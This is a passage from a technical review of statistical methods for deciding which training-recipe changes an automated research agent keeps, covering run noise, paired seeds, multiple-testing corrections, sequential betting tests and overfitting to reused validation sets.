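Heineman and colleagues measured how well 30 benchmarks separate models. They divided the largest score difference between any two models by the noise between checkpoints, after scaling both by the average score. For 1B models trained on 25 different datasets, this signal-to-noise ratio was 27.9 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but only 1.2 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that models this small can rarely solve.

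They then scored the same benchmarks by the loss on the correct answers, in bits per byte. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 1.9 to 88.6 on Minerva MATH, a harder math test. The change also made small experiments more useful. When scored by accuracy on Minerva MATH, 150M models ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as 1B models only 51% of the time, which is close to chance. When scored by bits per byte, they agreed 90% of the time.

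A benchmark with a high ratio may still miss a small change to a recipe, because the 25 datasets differed much more than two versions of a tuned recipe usually do. More questions don't always improve the ratio. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a better ratio than the full MMLU test of general knowledge, partly because many of the noisiest subjects contained wrong answer keys.

Agrusa and colleagues found an improvement that showed up clearly in loss but hardly at all in accuracy. Their new recipe for training with low-precision numbers lowered the training loss by 0.24% for the 8B model and 0.36% for the 30B model, much more than the loss varied between repeats. Only two of the 12 benchmark scores they compared differed between the old and new recipes by more than the variation between repeats.

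### How many runs a gain requires

Averaging n runs divides the noise by the square root of n. For a one-sided 5% test against a well-measured baseline, the average measured gain has to be at least 1.645 times this reduced noise. To pass the test 80% of the time, a change needs a true effect that is another 0.84 times the reduced noise above the threshold, or 2.49 times in total. The number of runs is therefore

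n = (2.49 × noise ÷ effect)²

With run noise of 0.0013 nats, detecting a gain of 0.0026 nats takes 2 runs and detecting a gain of 0.0005 takes 42. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. If the baseline isn't well measured and gets only as many runs as the candidate, each needs about twice as many, or 4 runs for the larger gain and 84 for the smaller one.

Running each of 1,000 candidates 42 times, at five minutes a run, would take 3,500 GPU-hours instead of 83. For the Greek models, Kirouane and Petrocheilos did not have the budget to confirm even their largest effect, 6.3 points, which they calculated would take about 11 runs per recipe in a two-sided test with 90% power. An effect of 3.2 points would take 40.

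The formula also needs a good estimate of the noise, which three runs don't provide. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the true noise runs from half to six times the standard deviation of three runs. With ten runs, it narrows to 0.7 to 1.8 times. Another way to improve the estimate, with fewer runs of each recipe, is to combine repeats of several recipes, as *Who Moved the Frontier?* did with 26 runs of eight recipes. This assumes that all the recipes are about equally noisy.

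The table compares noise with the gains measured in the same studies. The noise is a standard deviation, except for Agrusa and colleagues, where it is the largest difference in training loss among three repeats.

| Study | Model | Noise | Gains | Gain ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 163M | 0.012 nats | 0.013 to 0.090 nats | 1 to 7 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5B, batch size 64 instead of 32 | up to 0.0008 nats | 0.024 nats | about 30 |
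| Agrusa and colleagues | 8B | 0.027% | 0.24% | 9 |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30B | 0.06% | 0.36% | 6 |
| *Who Moved the Frontier?* | 50M, five-minute runs | 0.038 bits per byte | 0.11 and 0.34 bits per byte | 3 and 9 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek fine-tuning | 4.4 points | up to 6.3 points | up to 1.4 |

One run is enough to detect many of these gains. But some come from drastic changes, such as halving a model's depth, and researchers are more likely to publish large gains than small ones. An agent working on a well-tuned recipe usually finds smaller improvements. The 20 changes from Karpathy's two-day search together cut training time by 11%, an average of about half a percent each.

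Human researchers also often draw conclusions from differences close to the size of the noise. Recent studies of optimizers routinely rely on loss differences of around 0.01 nats, according to Liu and colleagues, who found a gap at least as large between runs with different seeds. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training across many machines, used one seed per configuration because of the cost and notes that related studies do the same.

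### Comparing changes on shared seeds

A cheaper way to reduce noise is to run the baseline and the candidate with the same seeds and compare them pair by pair. If a seed gives both recipes lucky initial weights, both losses fall and the difference between them stays about the same. For two recipes with run noise a and b, and a correlation r between their results on the same seeds, the variance of the difference is

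a² + b² − 2rab

If both recipes have the same noise, this simplifies to 2a²(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.9, the variance is a tenth of what it would be with unrelated seeds. In the worked example, detecting a gain of 0.0005 nats would then take 9 pairs of runs. The 9 baseline runs can be reused for every candidate, so each new candidate needs 9 runs instead of 42.

If the correlation is below 0.5, however, pairing is worse than comparing the candidate with the average of many baseline runs. That average adds almost no noise, while a single paired run adds noise of its own, and a weak correlation cancels too little of it.

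*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) shows how well pairing can work. It tested whether a 3B model learns better if it first trains on artificial sequences of brackets. Across three seeds, the baseline's average benchmark score was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, while the gain from bracket training varied less, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The scores with and without bracket training had a correlation of about 0.9.

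*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports results for two reinforcement learning methods on a 9B model, using the same three seeds for both. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.32 and 0.34 points for the two methods and 0.61 for the difference between them. If the runs had been independent, the standard deviation of the difference would have been about 0.47. Three pairs are too few to show that sharing seeds made the comparison noisier, but there is no sign that it helped.

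Pairing can fail because a seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, not how the program uses them. In Thomas's code, adding weights to the attention layers used up more random numbers, so later layers started from different weights even though the seed was still 42. When he made the input and output layers share weights, he avoided this by still generating the unneeded output weights and then discarding them. Giving the initial weights, data order and dropout separate seeds also helps, because a change to one then doesn't affect the others.

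Pairing also works less well when a change alters the course of training. Liu and colleagues compared runs with different learning rates on the same seeds, and adjusted the size of the weights so that the relative size of each update stayed the same. The losses of the 124M model stayed within about 0.002 to 0.003 nats of each other on average, compared with 0.011 or more when the seed changed. A new optimizer, by contrast, would change the updates from the first step, and by the end of training the two runs might share little of their random variation.

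Even when pairing works well, using one seed for a whole search is risky. The paired runs can show very precisely how much a change helps with that seed, but the change may help less with others. Estimating the true effect requires several shared seeds.

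## Statistical corrections for testing many changes

An agent that can't run each candidate dozens of times can instead require a better score from each one. Most standard ways to set that threshold use *p-values*. The p-value of a measured gain is the chance that a change with no effect would show a gain at least that large. In the main example, a gain of 0.0026 nats has a p-value of 2.3%. The usual 5% test accepts any change with a p-value below 5%. In the main example, it accepted 13 of the 20 real changes and 49 useless ones.

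### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 changes and a tolerated error rate of 5%, a change passes only if its p-value is below 0.005%. That requires a measured gain of 3.89 noise units, or 0.0051 nats.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of accepting even one useless change, called the *family-wise error rate*, at or below 5%. Schultzberg (2026) points out in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* that this guarantee needs no assumptions about how the results depend on each other. This is useful for an agent that compares every candidate with the same baseline, because the shared baseline makes the results related.

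The real changes have an average measured gain of only 2 noise units, so noise must add at least another 1.89 units for one to pass. This happens about 3% of the time. On average, the agent finds 0.6 of the 20 real changes, and it finds none in more than half of such searches.

Holm's method is slightly less strict. The agent sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/1,000, the next with 5%/999, and so on. It stops at the first one that fails and accepts those before it. Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never accepts fewer changes. It helps most when many changes are real, because each acceptance leaves fewer tests to correct for. With 20 real changes among 1,000, the threshold hardly changes, rising only to 5%/980 after all 20 are accepted.

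The size of the correction also depends on which metrics count as tests. Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's experimentation platform, separates success metrics, at least one of which must improve, from guardrail metrics, none of which may get worse. An experiment with two success metrics and ten guardrails should divide its significance threshold by two, because an extra guardrail can only make acceptance harder. Similarly, an agent that requires a lower loss and sets limits on memory and speed needs to correct only for the tests of loss.

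### Benjamini-Hochberg

For a long series of tests, avoiding even one false positive is usually far too strict a goal, as *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017) argues. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate instead. For 1,000 changes and a limit of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.01%, the second with 0.02%, the tenth with 0.1%, and so on.
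3. Find the last p-value in the list that is below its own threshold.
4. Accept that change and every change above it in the list.

The threshold falls from 3.7 noise units for the first change to 3.1 for the tenth, because ten very good scores probably include several real improvements, and one mistake among them is acceptable. If the results are independent, on average at most 10% of the accepted changes are false positives (a search that accepts nothing counts as 0%).

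In the main example, this method accepts only about 1.5 of the 20 real changes on average, along with 0.3 useless ones. In about a third of searches, it accepts nothing. The table compares the methods with one run per candidate and with four, which halves the noise.

| Rule | Real changes accepted, one run | Useless changes accepted, one run | Real, four runs | Useless, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
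| 5% test, no correction | 13 | 49 | 20 | 49 |
| Bonferroni or Holm, 5% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 11 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 10% | 1.5 | 0.3 | 17 | 2 |

Corrections remove false positives but can't make up for too few runs. With one run per candidate, most of the real improvements score no better than the luckiest useless changes, so any threshold that excludes the useless changes also excludes most of the real improvements. More runs without a correction aren't enough either, because a 5% test still lets through 49 useless changes. The agent needs both, though it can save compute by rerunning only the leading candidates.

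### Candidates that arrive one at a time

Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can accept any change. A keep-if-better loop has to decide after each run, because the next edit builds on the current recipe. The total number of candidates may also be unknown. *Online* methods control the false discovery rate in this situation. They are also useful in clinical trials that keep adding treatments, according to *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026).

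Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built one of these methods, called LORD, into a system for automated research. LORD treats the tolerated error rate as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each accepted change earns some back. The p-value threshold for candidate number t is

α(t) = γ(t) × W + (α − W) × [sum of γ(t − τ) over all earlier acceptances]

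where α is the target false discovery rate, W is the starting budget, and τ is the position of an earlier accepted candidate. The weights γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on get smaller and add up to 1, so the budget can last for an endless series of tests.

Sargsyan gives an example with a 5% target and a starting budget of 0.5%. The first candidate has a p-value of 0.009%, below its threshold of 0.027%, so the system accepts it, and the reward raises the next threshold to 0.247%. The second candidate's p-value of 4.8% would pass an ordinary 5% test but fails this one. The threshold then drops to 0.057% for the third candidate. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, the false discovery rate was about 1% with LORD and 41% with an ordinary 5% test.

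However, with these settings the agent would find almost nothing in the main example. The first candidate needs a measured gain of 3.5 noise units. If the agent accepts nothing, the hundredth needs 4.6 and the thousandth 5.1. From the third candidate on, the threshold is higher than Bonferroni's, because the budget has to cover candidates that may never be tested. If the 20 real changes are scattered at random through the search, the agent has only about a 5% chance of accepting any of them. An agent using LORD should therefore test its most promising ideas first, while the threshold is still relatively low.

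Some methods use the error budget more efficiently. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON, which counts large p-values to estimate how many of the tested hypotheses are false and adjusts its threshold to match. It helps most when a large share of the candidates are real, and would help little in a search where 98% are useless.

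LORD's guarantee also requires that earlier decisions don't affect the p-values of later useless changes. Each training run has fresh noise, but luck in the validation data carries over if the agent scores every candidate on the same file. Sargsyan's design avoids this by giving each hypothesis its own slice of validation data, which would require a lot of text for 1,000 candidates.

### Tests built on betting

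An agent might keep adding seeds until a change looks convincing. With an ordinary test this raises the error rate, because each look at the results is another chance for noise to pass the significance threshold. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimated that 73% of human experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence, which raised the false discovery rate from 33% to 40%.

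An *anytime-valid* test keeps its guarantee however often the agent looks and whenever it stops. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applied one to agents that rewrite their own instructions. The agent answers the same questions with its old and new instructions, and the test ignores any question that both versions get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets part of it on the new version winning each remaining question:

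new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(2w − 1))

Here w is 1 if only the new version is right and 0 if only the old version is right, and λ is the fraction of wealth that PACE bets. PACE sets λ to 0.5, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The agent commits to the new instructions once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%. This takes eight straight wins, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the questions run out first, the agent rejects the change.

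If the new version is no better, each bet is fair or worse, so the average wealth never rises above 1. The guarantee follows because a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. That limit covers the whole game, so checking the wealth after each question doesn't weaken the guarantee.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 questions to decide which changes to keep and 120 separate questions to check those decisions. In one experiment on grade-school math, the starting instructions included a deliberately harmful line that the agent could remove. A keep-if-better loop made 3.0 to 3.4 changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them showed no improvement on the separate questions. PACE made only the right change in each run. On the 3B model, it gained 74 percentage points on average, compared with 54 for the keep-if-better loop,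 whose results varied much more between runs.

In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the models' answers were partly random. The keep-if-better loop still made 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these were false positives, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made less than one change every three runs.

These results show the value of testing changes, but they are weaker evidence for betting in particular, because an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions also found the one real improvement and rejected the rest. The experiments also had only three to five repeats per setting.

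ZayxShawn states that PACE limits the error rate of each decision, not of the whole run. If 980 of 1,000 candidates are useless, a 5% limit on each still allows up to 49 false positives. Bonferroni's guarantee over the whole run would require the wealth to reach 20,000 instead of 20, which takes 25 straight wins. ZayxShawn also tried online control of the false discovery rate but found it too cautious, because at a strict setting it missed the real improvement. *Always-On Experimentation* (2026) combines the two ideas in a method called e-LOND, which limits the false discovery rate over an unknown number of treatments.

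PACE can also miss small improvements. When ZayxShawn made the harmful line milder, so that removing it gained 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average. This is partly because PACE bets half the wealth each time, so the wealth tends to grow only if the new version wins more than 63% of the questions that separate the two versions. A version that wins 60% is better than the old one, but testing it on more questions would make PACE less likely to accept it. Betting a fifth of the wealth would fix this but would require about 150 questions that separate the two versions.

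Other anytime-valid tests detect more real improvements from the same data. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), a study of automated improvements to robot control, found that repeatedly checking an ordinary test raised the false acceptance rate to 16.1%, about three times the intended level. A betting test lowered this rate to 0.3% and detected 61% of real improvements. Another anytime-valid test, which averages over many possible sizes of improvement, had a false acceptance rate of 0.7% and detected 86%.

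For changes to a training recipe, each bet has to be on a new training run, because one model's answers can't rule out a lucky seed. In the main example, a real change beats the baseline's average in 98% of runs. PACE would need at least eight runs to accept it, while an ordinary test with a fixed number of runs needs only two for 80% power. PACE needs more runs because it bets only on wins and losses, ignoring the size of each gain.

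### Accepting any change with a positive expected effect

The methods above all limit errors. An agent that aims instead to make the recipe as good as possible should take the Bayesian approach and accept any change whose expected true effect, after shrinkage, is positive. This approach tolerates false positives that do no harm and counts missed improvements as losses.

Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of μ and a spread of s, and the noise in a measured gain is e. Shrinkage toward the average gives

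expected true effect = (s² × measured gain + e² × μ) / (s² + e²)

which is positive when

measured gain > −μe²/s²

If the average candidate has no effect, μ is zero and so is the threshold. The agent should accept any candidate with a positive measured gain, meaning any p-value below 50%. A keep-if-better loop does this, so it is optimal if the average candidate has no effect, accepting a change has no other downside, and the agent has a precise estimate of the baseline's average score. An agent that compares each candidate with its luckiest score so far lacks such an estimate.

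The threshold rises quickly as the average proposal becomes more harmful. If true effects have a spread of 0.0005 nats and an average of −0.0001, and run noise is 0.0013, the agent should require a measured gain of 0.0007 nats. If the average is −0.0005, it should require 0.0034, or 2.6 times the run noise, and only about 3 in 1,000 candidates would pass. Running each candidate four times would lower that threshold to 0.0008, because the noise variance falls to a quarter. The right threshold therefore depends mostly on the average effect of the agent's proposals, which the agent can estimate from its own log if the log includes the failures.

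Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive the same rule for companies testing new products. In their example, the best bar is only 0.3 to 0.6 noise units, compared with 1.645 for the usual 5% test, even though the average innovation lowers revenue by 5%. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, show that the Bayesian rule is equivalent to a p-value threshold, whatever the distribution of true effects. At Netflix, where average effects are close to zero, the best p-value threshold was well above 5%, assuming that tests and launches cost nothing.

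### The cost of a false positive

How strict an agent should be depends on how much harm accepting a useless change would do. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform. They estimated that about 70% of the tested effects were zero and that 18% to 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false discoveries. They advise companies to expect about one in five successful tests to have no effect after launch.

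Schultzberg takes these figures as an argument for strict control. A false positive at Spotify leads a team to ship a feature that does nothing, which wastes engineering time and damages trust in the experiments. He argues that the Benjamini-Hochberg method comes from genetics, where researchers expect many real effects and can tolerate some errors among them, and that it lowers the standard of evidence in a setting that already produces too many false positives. He discusses several metrics within one experiment, not thousands of separate candidates, but his point about the harm from false positives applies to both.

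Others doubt that false positives are so harmful. A useless feature does not directly hurt users, and *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) suggests that a false discovery may waste only the money spent on implementing it. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues see a larger, indirect loss. They estimate that a company misses a gain of 1.95% if a false discovery leads it to stop looking for improvements. An agent that keeps searching avoids most of this loss.

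Even a small drawback to launching a change can determine whether it is worth adopting. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) calculated the best p-value threshold for accepting changes to Microsoft's Bing search engine, where most changes have tiny effects and a few have very large ones. If launching a change had no drawbacks, the company should accept any positive result with a p-value below 32%. If the drawbacks were equivalent to a 0.01% loss of quality, which is less than half the noise in a typical test, the threshold should be 0.85%. Most of the modest gains are luck, so after shrinkage they are close to zero and even a small drawback outweighs them.

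The same happens in the main example. None of the 1,000 changes is harmful, so if accepting a change carries no penalty, the agent should accept all of them, including those with a negative measured gain. It then gets all 20 real improvements along with 980 useless edits. In practice, each edit makes the code harder to understand and may slow training. Karpathy's instruction to weigh a small gain against ugly code is an informal penalty of this kind. The table expresses the penalty in nats, as the improvement in loss a team would give up to avoid one more edit.

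| Cost of each accepted change (nats) | Required measured gain (nats) | Real changes accepted | Useless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | 980 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 15 | 89 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0029 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.0013 | 0.0038 | 3 | 2 |

The ordinary 5% test would be right if the burden of each accepted change were equivalent to losing about 0.0002 nats. Bonferroni would be right only if that burden were 0.0023 nats, nearly 90% of the gain from a real improvement. That seems too high for most edits to a small research codebase, but it could be reasonable for a change to a very expensive training run.

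These calculations assume that the gains from different changes add up and that the agent tests each change once. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) state the first assumption in *A/B Testing*, an early version of their work on Bing. Goldberg and Johndrow (2017), in *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing*, found that a 5% threshold may be too strict in some settings, but suggest that companies may have kept it as rough protection against teams that test one variant after another until something passes. An agent can run through variants this way much faster than a team of people.

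The shape of the distribution also affects how to allocate runs. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) conclude that many small tests are better if most of the total gain comes from rare, very large successes, since even a noisy test can detect a huge effect. Otherwise, a few precise tests are better. One run per candidate therefore makes sense for finding a few large improvements to a poor recipe, but works badly for finding many small ones in a well-tuned recipe.

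### Correcting the reported score

An agent may choose well and still report too high a score for its choice. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that corrects the score and leaves the search alone. They designed it for choosing prompts and programs that use a language model. It works in five steps:

1. The search ends, and the researcher freezes a shortlist of candidates.
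2. All of them answer a set of questions that the search never used.
3. The researcher splits these questions at random into two halves. Scores on one half determine how much weight each candidate gets, and scores on the other half measure the weighted result.
4. The researcher repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.
5. A bootstrap, which randomly reweights the questions many times, produces an error bar that includes the uncertainty about which candidate is best.

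In each split, SIREN chooses a candidate on one set of questions and measures it on another, so luck on the questions used to choose it doesn't raise its score. On math and law questions, the best raw score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimates were within 0.2 points of it.

But this comparison favors SIREN, because the reference value is based on SIREN's own choice rule. SIREN spreads the weight over the whole shortlist instead of picking the top candidate. With the paper's settings, a candidate with 35% accuracy gets only about 5% more weight than one with 30%, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist, which is below the best score. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own choice rule, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best raw score and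 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the apparent bias therefore came from the difference between choosing the best candidate and choosing almost at random.

SIREN's mathematical guarantee covers an agent that always takes the top candidate only if there is a clear gap between the best candidates. In simulations with near ties, error bars meant to contain the right answer 95% of the time did so only 89.8% of the time when the method picked a single winner, compared with at least 93.7% for the weighted version. SIREN also corrects only for luck in the questions, so if the shortlisted models were trained with different recipes, their scores still include luck from the training runs.

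### Picking the best candidate before the test

All of these methods can fail if the agent selects among results before the test. Suppose it trains ten versions of a change once each and submits only the best result to a 5% test. If all ten are useless, the best one passes 40% of the time, because its p-value is the smallest of ten.

If an agent makes ten comparisons for each of 1,000 changes, Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg should correct for 10,000 comparisons, not 1,000. This raises the Bonferroni threshold from 3.9 to 4.4 noise units. LORD also deducts too little from its error budget, because it assumes that a useless change has a p-value below 5% only 5% of the time. Sargsyan warns that no correction can fix a biased p-value.

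Betting doesn't help if the agent bets on the same questions it used to choose the candidate. The candidate is already known to have done well on them, so the bets are no longer fair, and the wealth can reach 20 far more than 5% of the time. PACE's guarantee assumes that the candidate is fixed before the bets begin, and SIREN's assumes that the shortlist is fixed before anyone looks at the evaluation questions.

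Shrinkage is less sensitive to this problem. If the agent knows the noise and the distribution of true effects, the expected effect of a change depends only on its own score, no matter how many others the agent tried. But the agent usually has to estimate that distribution from its log. If the log contains only the best of every ten versions, the average measured gain is 0.0020 nats even when no version has a real effect. The agent would mistake this for the average true effect and shrink its scores toward 0.0020 instead of zero.

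One solution is to record every version and correct for all of them. Another is to choose freely and then test the chosen version on evidence that wasn't used to choose it. Sargsyan's system does this by hiding the validation files from the code that searches for good settings, so even a search over hundreds of settings counts as one test. For a training recipe, this evidence must include both a new training run and new data. Controlling the false discovery rate is harder when agents reuse data or revise a hypothesis after seeing the results, and *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) lists both as open problems.

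## Overfitting to a validation set that is used again and again

Autoresearch never trains a model on its validation file, but every decision to keep or revert an edit passes a little information about the file into the recipe. After enough decisions, the recipe may include edits that help only on that text. Retraining with new seeds doesn't expose the problem, because the retrained models are scored on the same file.

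### How scores can reveal the answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an attack on machine learning competitions that shows how much information scores can carry. Entrants guess hidden yes-or-no labels, and a public leaderboard shows how each entry scored on 4,000 of them. An attacker who knows nothing about the task can proceed as follows:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
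2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each label, take the majority vote of those lists.

Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random lists, the combined list would get about 61% of the 4,000 labels right. On any other labels it would get about 50%, because the lists are random. The best single list of the 1,000 would score only about 52.6%, so using the feedback to combine lists overstates accuracy by about four times as much as using it to pick the best one.

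An agent in a keep-if-better loop has no such plan, but it also stacks changes that each did well on the same data. If several of them did well partly because they happened to suit that particular validation text, all of that luck adds to the final recipe's validation score.

### Limits on the error

For a fixed list of models, the error is easy to limit. Suppose that each validation example gives a score between 0 and 1, as accuracy does, and that the researcher chooses all k models before seeing any scores. With n independent examples, the chance that at least one model's average score is off by more than ε is at most

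2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this chance to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 4,000 examples, the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points for one model, 3.6 for 1,000 models and 4.7 for a million. A large search therefore needs only a little more validation data than a small one.

The attacker's combined list is off by 11 points, three times the margin for 1,000 models. That margin still holds for the random lists, which the attacker wrote without seeing any scores, but it doesn't apply to the combined list because the attacker built it from the scores. When the leaderboard reveals precise scores, the error after k entries can grow in proportion to √(k/n), much faster than the logarithm in the formula for a fixed list.

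We can still bound the error of an agent that learns only whether each model beat the best so far. Its final model depends on the validation set only through a string of yes-or-no answers. If there are N possible strings, the agent could have ended up with at most N different models, and the formula for a fixed list applies to all N.

A thousand yes-or-no answers allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, which is far too many for a useful limit. But in a typical search nearly all the answers are "no". If the agent accepts only seven of 1,000 changes, the string depends only on which seven, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ possibilities. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use this to derive a margin of error for the j-th improvement:

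ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)), where N is the number of ways to choose j − 1 items from T − 1

Here T is the maximum number of models the agent may test, and δ is the chance of error allowed for that improvement. The baseline counts as both the first model and the first improvement. The researcher must set the limits on the number of tests and improvements in advance.

With 5,000 validation examples, 50 tests and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. With a baseline and 1,000 changes, of which seven are accepted, the margin would be about 6.8 points, compared with 3.3 for a fixed list of 1,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so the actual error is usually much smaller. They also don't apply directly to loss in nats, because it has no upper limit.

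Karpathy's agent reads the exact score of every run, including those it rejects, so it learns more than whether each change was accepted. It could notice that two rejected changes were nearly accepted and try them together.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Some algorithms protect a validation set by controlling what the researcher learns from it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout:

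1. The researcher submits a model, and the algorithm computes its average score on the training set and on the hidden holdout set.
2. If the two scores are close, the algorithm confirms that the training score is about right and reveals nothing else.
3. If they are far apart, the algorithm returns the holdout score with some random noise added.

The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing any one person's data. No single holdout example has much effect on the answers, so the researcher can't learn the quirks of particular examples. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the researcher doesn't overfit too often. The number of times step 3 may occur grows only with the square of that size.

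A neural network that has memorized some of its training data would use up this allowance quickly, because its training score would be too good every time. An agent could avoid this by using an ordinary validation set instead of the training set.

Blum and Hardt's own algorithm, the Ladder, is simpler. It requires a minimum improvement, η, and works as follows:

1. Compute the new model's loss on the hidden data.
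2. If the loss is lower than the best announced so far by more than η, announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

With losses between 0 and 1 and an η of 0.01, the Ladder can announce only about 100 improvements, no matter how many models someone submits. Submitters learn almost nothing about the validation set from rejected models. For k submitted models and n validation examples, a well-chosen η keeps the error at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly with k. No method can get the error below about √(log(k)/n), even if the list of models is fixed in advance.

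The Ladder guarantees an accurate score only for the best model so far. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately score every model when many more than n² models are chosen in response to earlier scores.

η can be hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder that requires an improvement of about one standard error. In their test with the random-guess attack, the ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from picking the best of the random lists. On 1,785 real entries to a competition on photo quality, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

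A keep-if-better loop is close to a Ladder with η set to zero. Blum and Hardt suggest that many researchers work this way, checking only whether their latest model beats their best one, which may be why reusing a holdout set often does little harm. The protection is weaker when many agents pool their results. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy is proportional to the number of accounts a participant controls. By that formula, the 35 Hyperspace agents would need 35 times as much validation data as one agent.

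### What happened to heavily used benchmarks

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, provides a natural test of how much overfitting occurs in practice. It divides each test set at random into a public part, used for the scores that entrants see during the competition, and a private part, used to determine the winners. If entrants overfit to the public part, their private scores should be worse than their public ones.

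Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, one of which had more than 35,000 entries. In nearly all of these 34, public and private scores rose together. The average difference between the two scores in a competition was usually within 2 percentage points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one.

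The best entries had been through the most selection, so Roelofs and colleagues checked the top 10% separately. They found some signs of overfitting, but the differences were only about 1 point in the largest competitions. They also calculated that many competitions had more large differences than a random split alone would produce, though similar entries can produce the same pattern.

Five competitions had much larger gaps. One had not split its data properly, and the others had small test sets, including one with 90 public examples and one with data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples.

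Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. They collected new test images by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into three parts:

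drop = overfitting to the old test set + difference in difficulty + sampling error

Sampling error could explain only about 1 point on ImageNet. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. The newer models' accuracy dropped less, whereas overfitting from years of tuning on the old test images should have made it drop more. On CIFAR-10, an older VGG network fell from 93.0% to 84.9%, while the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

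"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Accuracy returned almost to its original level on a test set made up of only the easiest new images. This doesn't rule out a little overfitting, because a change in difficulty could hide it. The Kaggle results are stronger evidence, since a random split makes the two parts equally difficult on average.

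Bertran and colleagues review several explanations for why there was so little overfitting. Competing models often make the same mistakes, so luck in the test set affects them equally. If two models are each 80% accurate on 10,000 examples, and only one of them is right on 10% of those examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points. If their mistakes were unrelated, it would be nearly 0.6. Tasks with many possible answers are also harder to exploit by guessing. Bertran and colleagues add that a successful recipe is usually a short list of familiar choices, which leaves little room to fit the quirks of a dataset.

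Automated tuning gives similar results. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting of this kind in about 60% of tuning runs. Bertran and colleagues note that when it did occur, it was usually mild but sometimes led to settings worse than the defaults.

All these studies show that large gains on a reused test set are usually real. They provide less evidence about the small gains an agent finds in a well-tuned recipe. An overestimate of half a point hardly matters when models differ by ten points, but it could account for the entire measured gain from a minor change.

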